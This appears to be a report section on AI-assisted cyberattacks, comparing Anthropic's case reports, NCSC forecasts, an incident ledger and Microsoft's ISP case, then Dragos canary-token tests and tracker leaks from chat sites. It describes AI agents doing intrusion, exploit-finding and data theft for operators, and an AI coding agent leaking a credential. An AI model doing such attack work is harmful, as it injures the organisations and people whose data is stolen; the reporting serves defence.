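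The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education technology company and citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran a research programme that continued while its members were away. Agents searched security products for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the maker, then wrote and tested code to exploit them. One process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product.

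Finding zero-days has usually required rare expertise, so Claude probably let these operators attempt harder work as well as more of it. It is difficult to judge how much harder, because "possible" findings can be false alarms and the group knew enough to set up a laboratory and test them. Thirteen other agents gathered public military and government material on a schedule, which is laborious but needs less skill. The victims whose networks the group's members worked inside themselves were all in China. This is odd for an espionage operation and suggests that much of the group's foreign activity was automated scouting.

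#### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The strongest evidence that AI replaced skill comes from GTG-50014. This is Anthropic's label for several groups of criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic writes that the operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data from a target, and may not have understood the systems they had entered. Claude explored the systems, wrote the programs it needed and kept going until the task was done.

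In one attack, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers and copied more than 2,100 access tokens for over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Other victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data and an airline whose breached systems held tens of millions of passenger records.

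Some of these people also made elementary mistakes. One French-speaking operator automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys and passwords left inside them, but exposed the address of one of the servers and several of the operator's own credentials. One would expect such basic mistakes in a system this large if AI had supplied part of the engineering, though skilled hackers can be careless too.

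However, ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials, which take less skill to use than new flaws take to find. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. If true, this suggests some real ability, or at least an AI that could find flaws worth paying for. AI seems to have replaced detailed knowledge of each victim's systems, but the criminals already knew how to get access and make money from data. They also used victims' AI accounts, including one stolen key that they used to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

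#### How much of the conclusion holds?

These cases give strong evidence that chatbots multiply the skills people already have, but only partial evidence that they replace skills people lack. The hacktivist's case is the hardest to classify because nobody outside Anthropic knows what this person could do before using AI. The hacktivist clearly did work that would usually need several specialists, but may already have had some of their skills.

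Anthropic also selected its examples, which it describes as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found. Martin notes that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Unskilled people who asked Claude for help and failed would not appear in such a report. Although the cases can show that small groups now run large campaigns, readers can't tell from them how often beginners succeed.

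Anthropic's narrower claim, that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication, is better supported. The Russian spies, the criminals and the hacktivist all used agents to attack many organisations and process what they stole. Consistent with this, Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used a fairly ordinary range of techniques. The claim can hold even if AI has not turned beginners into experts, as long as it gives capable amateurs the reach of a team.

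### People still chose the targets

According to Anthropic, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to profit from the results, and reviewed what the agents found. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described humans as often overseers rather than hands-on operators. In the hacktivist's case, the choice of targets was the political part of the campaign. A person had decided that this movement's supporters should be searchable by name, even though agents could do the work of copying a membership list.

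In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic expects autonomy mainly to reduce the effort an attack takes, which would make it worthwhile to attack targets that were once too minor. Small political organisations and their suppliers may well be among them, since they can hold very sensitive data but have little money for security.

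The other limit is that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, deceptive emails, exposed services and unpatched software, all of which defenders know well. This seems to conflict with the hacktivist's "previously undocumented" WordPress flaw and the zero-days from Changsha, but Anthropic presumably means that the flaws were new while the kinds of attack were familiar. A small party that runs its own website can prepare for familiar attacks by limiting what the site stores and keeping backups out of an intruder's reach, but it can't install a fix for a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.

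## What security agencies forecast and what the attack records show

Anthropic's case reports show that some attackers have run large campaigns with AI, but not how common such campaigns are or how fast they are spreading. Security agencies have been trying to predict this since 2024. By late 2026, researchers had gathered enough cases to count and compare with those predictions.

### The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

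The NCSC's 2023 post gave the views of two technical directors. The agency's later forecasts are formal intelligence assessments, which draw on classified material as well as public sources and use fixed terms for probability. On the scale British intelligence analysts share, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" 95 or more.

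The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. It also estimated how much different attackers would gain at each stage of an attack, on a scale that rises from minimal to moderate to "uplift" to significant uplift.

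| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and code that exploits flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
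| Spreading through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The agency expected the largest gains in deception, because a chatbot can write a convincing email without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal a fraud. It expected almost no gain in lateral movement, spreading from the first computer an attacker enters to others on the same network. It thought both this work and writing malware would still depend on human expertise, so any limited gain would "highly likely" go to people who were already capable.

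That seems to conflict with the moderate gain for novices in the table's row on malware, but the NCSC probably expected novices to get their tools from others. It was "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. The whole forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society.

The NCSC updated its view in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It was almost certain that attackers were using AI to study victims, look for flaws, write basic malware and process stolen data. It thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development to 2027 would be the use of AI to help find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups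 would adapt commercial and open-source models. Novices would gain "from a low base", mostly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 and said skilled people would need to stay involved. It gave only a "remote chance" (5 percent or less) that everyone would have AI for defence by then, and so expected a divide between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not. It also warned that technical surprise was "likely". The assessment covers only break-ins, not influence operations.

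### Which forecasts have held

Attackers have mostly improved old methods instead of inventing new ones, as expected. Anthropic found familiar kinds of attack in GTG-1002's espionage and in the campaigns it described in 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the danger exists because of old weaknesses, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

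Another forecast came true early. In 2025 the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI-driven automation to avoid detection and work at a larger scale. One of its examples was rapid changes to malware, and the Russian-aligned group GTG-20006 had agents making such changes in 2026.

The NCSC's forecast was most clearly wrong about lateral movement. In January 2024, the agency predicted that AI would give even the most capable states only a minimal gain in it over the two years to January 2026. But in September 2025, GTG-1002 had Claude do most of this work. The NCSC had considered models that made an expert's existing methods more efficient, and its assessment did not discuss agents.

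The agency also seems to have overestimated how much attackers would need special models. It expected gains in finding zero-days to go to skilled groups that could fine-tune a model or build their own. But the group in Changsha used Claude, a commercial product, to search for zero-days, and GTG-1002, which was probably state-backed, also used Claude. The NCSC did, however, write in 2024 of a "realistic possibility" that expertise, equipment and money would matter less as better models spread.

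The forecast about full automation has held so far, partly because it is narrow. People still chose the targets in the campaigns Anthropic described, so none of those attacks was automatic from end to end. The claim that *skilled* people would have to stay involved looks weaker, because some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates may not have understood the systems they had entered.

The NCSC was most confident in its prediction that AI would increase the volume of attacks, but this prediction is much harder to check. In 2024 the NCSC proposed that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a new criminal group or a serious flaw in a popular program. Measuring how much of the increase is due to AI requires knowing whether the attackers used AI,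 and victims usually can't tell.

### The warnings of 2026

The NCSC's statements became more urgent in 2026. In June, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. In 2025, the agency had made a more modest claim with more confidence, saying that AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws.

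On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement. The agencies wrote that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk to governments and businesses over the coming months, and that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Martin quotes them putting it more bluntly: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The NCSC's allies share its concern, but the statement isn't independent confirmation because Britain helped to write it.

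In its annual review, published in November, the NCSC judged AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change attackers' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). It also released *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), a new assessment that looks ahead to 2028.

Most of the news coverage was about critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and here the wording of the probabilities became less consistent. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), said the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) has "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, also used "likely", while Martin quotes the agency as calling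 a development in AI-powered malware "highly likely". "Likely" and "highly likely" may belong to slightly different judgements. Writing "will" instead of "likely" leaves out a chance of between a quarter and nearly a half that the event won't happen.

How to judge the NCSC's forecast also depends on what counts as an AI-powered attack. Guru and colleagues report that GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries in 2025. If espionage with an AI agent counts, the event that the NCSC forecasts for Britain by 2028 has already happened elsewhere. Malware or ransomware that shuts down a power company would be a different and much more serious kind of attack, and no case described so far in this report involves one.

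Horne put most of the blame on neglected technology. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," Constantin quotes him as saying. Martin reports that Horne saw a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the analysts' scale, so nobody can score this forecast as they can those of 2024 and 2025.

The strongest wording came at the start of December, when Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He argued that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". His title refers to what the models can do. The following records can partly show how far attackers have used these abilities.

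### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is the most detailed count of what attackers ask a chatbot to do. Anthropic banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks or its investigators found them. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity, extracted the hacking methods from the summaries and matched them to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 distinct techniques.

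Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware development was the most common activity, at 560 accounts (67.3 percent). The broader category of developing tools and other capabilities, which includes malware, covers 574 accounts (69 percent). About 65 percent sought help disguising files or code, and about 55 percent sought help disabling a victim's defences.

Far fewer accounts, 54 or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement inside a victim's network. The NCSC's low expectations of 2024 therefore fit most of the attackers in this study fairly well, although they were wrong about what AI could do for a group like GTG-1002.

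Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but part of this connection comes from how they built the score, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Someone already moving through a victim's network will tend to score high on impact.

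Because the parts of the score are added together, an account can also score well above zero without a known victim. The researchers designed it this way so that working malware would attract attention before anyone used it. The score is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it does not measure damage, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

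#### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second, the study's best-known result. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. The study also found that attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into networks towards working inside them. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

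These changes in method are small compared with the jump in risk. Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques and their frequency changed little over the year, and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Attackers may have used similar techniques more effectively, or made fuller use of agents, which a list of techniques would not capture. Alternatively, many accounts may have been just below the medium-risk threshold, so that a modest rise in scores moved them over it.

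The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at finding dangerous accounts. This is a serious possibility because the company began building a classifier for attacks by agents after the extortion case it published in August 2025, close to the middle of the study period. If the classifier worked, it would have caught more attackers who used agents in the second half, even if their real number had stayed the same.

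Selection affects the figures in several other ways. The study includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out attackers who ran open-weight models and those careful enough to avoid detection. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to map, which favours heavy users over people who asked a few questions and stopped. Eighty percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and people who choose a programming tool probably write more malware and fewer deceptive emails than attackers in general.

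Anthropic also reports in the study that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller difference than one might expect. The company concludes that AI now carries out technical work for people who could not have done it themselves. That is plausible, but attackers who asked for help with a technique may not have used it successfully, and the detail requirement probably removed many novices who got nowhere.

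### A public ledger of incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public list of cyberattacks since 2023 in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or probably did, whichever company made the model. The security writer Daniel Miessler explains in his newsletter that he built it to find out how much attackers really use AI (Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks.

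Each entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. In the 146 entries graded "confirmed", the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI, and had evidence such as recovered prompts. In the 110 graded "strong", a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces, such as code that looked machine-written. The other 33 are only "suspected", and some of these are based on the attacker's own boast.

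The ledger also separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which it did attack work partly or wholly on its own.

| Year | Incidents | AI only assisted | AI carried out attack work | Share in which AI carried out attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

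Incidents in which AI only assisted rose from 67 in 2025 to 98 in 2026, while those in which it did attack work rose from 13 to 79. The second group accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase, or 66 of the 97 additional incidents.

Miessler describes such cases as AI "running the attack", which is too strong for most of them. Of the 92 incidents in the fourth column, the ledger classes 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Those 25, about 9 percent of all the incidents listed, are the only ones that could count against the NCSC's forecast on full automation, and only if the attacks were also advanced and no skilled person had set them up.

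#### What the ledger can't count

According to its front page, the ledger counts published reports and "what got noticed and written up, which is not the same as what happened". Interest in AI attacks grew greatly between 2024 and 2026, so investigators now look for signs of AI that they would once have ignored. More providers also publish reports on misuse, and a single report can add several entries. Five of the 27 incidents of 2024, for example, involve state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed together that February.

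The 45 percent is a share of published AI cases, not of all cyberattacks. It is probably also too high as a share of AI-assisted attacks. An agent breaking into a company is news, but a criminal using a chatbot to correct an email no longer is, so cases like the email have become less likely to enter the ledger.

The kinds of incident have changed too. Going by their labels, all five entries for 2023 and ten of the 27 for 2024 involve faked voices, faces or videos, such as a cloned chief executive on a call. A person carries out the deception in these frauds, so they provide little evidence about whether a language model could hack a network. Without them, the 2024 figure is none of 17 instead of none of 27.

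The absence of AI attack work from those 17 cases is still informative, because we would expect about three if AI had done such work in 2024 as often as in the 2025 reports. A genuine AI-run attack would have been major news in 2024, and it is unlikely that every investigator who found one kept quiet. The ledger is therefore good evidence that such attacks went from very rare to fairly numerous within two years, though it can't establish how numerous.

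Much of the evidence also comes from few sources. Only 57 of the ledger's 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database. The ledger identifies the model in 119 cases. It also overlaps with Anthropic's own publications. One "confirmed" entry, for ransomware sold to people who can't write code, appears to involve the seller whom Anthropic described in 2025. Agreement between the company's study and the ledger is therefore not independent confirmation.

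AI moved through networks for 6.5 percent of the accounts Anthropic banned and did attack work in 45 percent of the 2026 incidents, but these figures measure different things in different groups. Anthropic's accounts include many people who wrote malware and may never have attacked anyone, while an incident normally enters the ledger because somebody was attacked. Attack work is also a much wider category than moving through networks, and the study of the accounts ended in March 2026.

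Miessler's companion site tracks "harnesses", the kind of software that Anthropic calls a framework. Of the 154 open-source harnesses he counts, Miessler found 14 in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven in confirmed breaches. Most of the 154 have no known criminal use, and many exist for legitimate security testing.

### What the victim's servers recorded

One of these testing tools appeared in an attack on an internet service provider (ISP) that Microsoft investigated from the victim's side. Microsoft described the break-in on 1 December 2026 without naming the ISP. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) summarises the findings.

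About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was already searching the ISP's subscriber records, which held names, addresses, telephone numbers and connection locations. The attacker then planted remote-control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. When those servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, the attacker built a relay inside the network within minutes. The attacker did much of this in parallel, collecting data while spreading to new machines.

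Microsoft was also struck by how the attacker dealt with failure. When a login or connection failed, the attacker changed the account, tool or route and kept trying until something worked. Microsoft found the techniques themselves "largely familiar". A skilled person also learns from failed attempts, and an ordinary script can be just as quick, but it is harder for either to do both at once on several servers. The combination of speed and adjustment therefore points to an agent.

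The more direct evidence is that the ISP's servers were communicating with a machine that hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform built for authorised security tests. But Microsoft said this "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work. The servers recorded the commands they received, but not who or what wrote them.

Microsoft could see the damage almost to the minute but had to guess at the cause. An AI provider such as Anthropic has the prompts, so it can see whether a person typed an instruction or an agent worked it out, but it often has to guess what happened to the victim. An investigator with both the prompts and the record of the damage could say how much AI contributed to a break-in, but different companies usually hold them.

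The NCSC had forecast that AI would help attackers least with spreading from server to server, but in this case that was among the quickest parts of the attack. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the company that reported it had no access to the model's logs, so its report is separate evidence for Anthropic's account.

ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the open-source version in late November because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News reports that within the previous month this attacker had replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same infrastructure with a modified version of another tool, ARTEX, renamed "Hounded".

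### More flaws, but no matching rise in exploitation

In early November 2026, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. If AI had made attackers so much more productive, one would expect them to be exploiting many more flaws.

Officials nevertheless saw the surge itself as a sign that AI was transforming the field, according to Martin. Horne said, for example, that the core project of Linux, the operating system most servers run on, had alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

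Much of the surge is good news, because software makers and security researchers also use AI to search for flaws, and a flaw usually enters the public record so that people can fix it. The record is therefore a better measure of how many flaws are being found than of how much danger there is. The surge is evidence for the NCSC's 2025 forecast that searching for flaws would be AI's most significant contribution, although the agency was thinking mainly of attackers.

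Defenders may have more to do even if attackers exploit a smaller share of known flaws. In an invented example, the number of known flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that attackers exploit falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The number of exploited flaws still rises from 1,000 to 1,500, and each needs an urgent fix.

Exploitation could also rise later, because attackers need time to work on newly published flaws and can study each published fix to see where to look. Organisations that take a month to install fixes have more trouble deciding which to install first when many come out at once. The NCSC expected attackers to benefit, because it thought AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its use.

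A count of exploited flaws also does not measure harm. Each flaw counts once, whether a spy uses it a single time or criminals use it against ten thousand servers, so AI could let attackers reach many more victims through the same flaws without changing the count.

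## Two experiments on who else reads a prompt

Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 and the French-speaking hacktivist in detail because a provider can read what its customers send. In late 2026, two groups of researchers published tests of who else can read prompts. HD Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, planted secrets in prompts and waited for someone to use them. A group at Stony Brook University in New York recorded what chat websites sent to advertising and analytics companies.

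The NCSC's 2023 post was mainly about a single provider receiving and storing a prompt. Both groups found that prompts often reach other companies too.

### A different secret in every prompt

A thief who reads a stolen prompt normally leaves no sign that its author could notice. To get around this, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026, each containing bait that a thief could use and that appeared nowhere else. Moore published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). He also created Metasploit, a well-known toolkit for testing computer security, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

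The bait consisted of passwords, web links, server names and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The AWS keys were real, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos logged all activity. Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary token, after the birds miners used to detect gas.

Suppose the team sends one key to provider A and a different key to provider B, publishes neither, and makes both too long to guess. If someone tries the second key a week later, it must have come, directly or indirectly, from the prompt sent to provider B. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting. If the team had reused one key in many prompts, it would have learned only that one of them had leaked.

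A key isn't always enough to identify the company responsible, because one company may pass a prompt to another. So Moore's team also mapped the routes, using what he calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". (Traceroute is a program that lists the machines a message passes through, and inference means running a model to get an answer.) Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes the team traced included a system it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden fragments of text to every prompt.

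Developers use most of the services in Moore's results to connect their own programs to a model. These services include hosting providers, which run models on their machines and charge for each use, and routers, which pass each request to one of many hosts. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, explains that the router OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers and lets customers ask for the cheapest or fastest host. The team's prompts also reached a Chinese AI lab's models, a large US provider's search service and an open marketplace where the lowest bidder got the request.

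People may depend on these companies without having heard of them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, a hosting provider, exposed some chats with the assistant in Notion, a popular program for notes and documents.

### Break-ins at three providers

Moore's team found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The providers were also processing real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

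The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The team had sent each key in a single request to the same provider during a few short periods in late October, and the thief got every request sent in those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore's team inferred from this pattern that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, but nobody has published an investigation of the provider's own systems.

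The thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add new users to keep access. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. In November this attacker began using ARTEX, the AI testing tool that also appeared, under another name, in the internet service provider break-in that Microsoft investigated. Here the attacker used it only to check that stolen keys still worked. The shared tool is only weak evidence that the same people were behind both attacks.

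In the other two break-ins, the attackers took some requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

### Sellers who kept the prompts and a lab that opened the links

Other leaks came from sellers on the marketplace, who didn't need to break in. They offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, tried by hand to log in with passwords from two prompts, then tried several of the AWS keys. One of those keys had come through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

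Moore's team also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The lab did this for about two-thirds of the requests marked as zero data retention or no data collection, so the marking evidently gave no protection. Prompts sent to US companies that resold the lab's models had the same result. Customers who chose an American host to keep their data from a Chinese company may therefore have failed.

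Software may open a link in a prompt to fetch a page for the answer or to check it for malware, so an opened link doesn't show that a person read the prompt. But 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That may be right, but the person could also have found the missing characters in a stored list of links. The episode is strong evidence that someone kept the link for 24 days, but weaker evidence that they kept the rest of the prompt.

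Chinese companies returned to the links, and so did one large US provider, which kept visiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers from its platform and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of these withdrawals were precautions, so 125 is not a count of leaks. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos' method to test providers continually, checking whether they forward requests to others, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

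By 1 December OpenRouter had not said which three providers it had removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named the three that attackers broke into either. Outsiders, including customers deciding whether to change their passwords, can't tell whether these are the same companies unless a provider or OpenRouter has contacted them.

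Some providers did publish their own accounts. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that some prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent had put a credential into the company's public code, and an outsider used it to download prompts that Together AI had saved for testing. The download included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Here accidental publication made the theft possible, although David C and Paul J had treated the two as separate risks.

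MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded on 24 November. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that the company's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some that OpenRouter listed as zero-retention, saved them in a log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed. It also said that, apart from the visits to the links, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked. MiniMax's account resembles what Dragos reported about the unnamed lab, but Dragos hasn't said that the lab is MiniMax.

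Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It advised users of three of the models on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked and to revoke any exposed keys and passwords.

Rašić argues that "this was no security breach", because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. That reasonably describes the marketplace sellers, but it can't be right about the three hosting providers, where Dragos found intruders.

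### What the planted secrets could not detect

The test detects a theft only if someone uses the bait. A thief who reads a company's plans, sells the prompts without reading them or recognises the AWS keys as a trap would go unnoticed. The count of three break-ins is therefore a minimum, and a provider whose bait nobody used may still have leaked prompts.

The results also don't give a rate, because Dragos has not published a full list of the services with the number of prompts each received. The three compromised providers might be a large or a small share of those it tested. The prompts were unusual because they contained working cloud keys, which attract thieves who want computing power or access to a company. The test is therefore weaker evidence about who might be interested in a question about a divorce.

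The findings don't easily apply to someone typing into a large provider's own app, because that prompt usually passes through fewer companies. Choosing a well-known company may reduce the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the company won't keep what it receives, as the US provider that kept revisiting a link shows.

Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from worry about break-ins. But its main claims have some outside support, because OpenRouter acted on them, MiniMax acknowledged opening links, and Together AI found planted credentials among its stolen prompts.

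### What zero data retention can and can't promise

Even if a provider deletes every prompt after answering it, an intruder can copy the prompt while the model is processing it, because the provider holds it in readable form during that time. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into one of its servers through a flaw in the software that runs the models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's "confidential mode".

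The promise also binds only the company that made it. A router may send the request to a host, which may send it to the model's developer, and according to Dragos each company along the way can see the whole prompt and answer. A customer who has an agreement with the first company may not know the others exist.

A company that means to keep a zero-retention promise may still overlook one of its own systems. MiniMax's security software, for example, logged the links even from zero-retention requests. Customers can't inspect a provider's machines for such copies. Planted secrets are one of the few ways to check from outside, and they reveal only copies that someone later uses.

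OpenRouter's settings can also mislead people. Customers can exclude providers that train on their data, but this doesn't exclude providers that only store it. That requires a separate setting, which allows storage by default.

Zero data retention is still worth having. The prompts stolen from Together AI were ones it had saved, and a thief in November can't download prompts that a provider deleted in July. Deleted prompts also can't turn up in an exposed database or a court file. Zero retention can cut the time a prompt is at risk from months to seconds, if every company that handles the prompt complies.

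Dragos recommends choosing the host directly, checking that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding resale marketplaces. Leaving passwords and private links out of prompts is free. The surest protection is to run an open-weight model on one's own machine, but the cheapest complete computer on Dragos' list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks most teams would find a local model worthwhile only for their most sensitive work.

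### Trackers on 42 chat websites

A prompt can also leak from the web page where the user types it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2026) tested 42 chat services for such leaks. Twenty-five were general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other 17 specialised in education, health or law.

In May 2026 the researchers opened each service in a fresh browser, created a free account if the service required one, and accepted any cookies. They asked the general chatbots about the weather in a city and then, in a new chat, for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They asked the specialised services one ordinary question and one sensitive question, such as one about immigration status or anxiety medication. They then switched between the two chats and ended the session.

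The browser recorded everything it sent out. The researchers searched these records for the exact prompt, the user's email address and the title the service gave the chat. They counted only data sent to outside companies for advertising, analytics or similar tracking, not data sent to companies that host a website or process its payments.

| What the service sent to outside trackers | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and law (17) | All (42) |
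|---|---|---|---|
| The chat's title | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| The user's exact prompt | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Part of the chat, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Part of the chat and the email address, both to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The list of 21 leaking services includes iAsk twice, once as an educational tool and once for a "companion mode" that offers emotional support. The list therefore covers 20 different services, which hardly changes the result.

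Each prompt to a general chatbot caused the browser to send an average of 540 requests, 118 of them to trackers. The specialised services sent fewer requests, but about 40 percent went to trackers, compared with 22 percent for the general chatbots. Google received more than 40 percent of the tracker traffic from the general chatbots, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received over 70 percent.

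Much of this traffic contained nothing from the chat. Only about 3 percent of requests to trackers from health services contained a title, a prompt or an email address, compared with 24 percent from education services. The amounts varied greatly between services. For each prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the user's exact words.

### How a tracker comes to see a chat

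Website owners add trackers to their pages to count visitors and find out which advertisements work. A tracker is a small program, usually written by another company, that runs on the page in the visitor's browser. It can read what the page contains and send it to that company. Encryption between the browser and the website doesn't prevent this, because the text on the page is not encrypted inside the browser.

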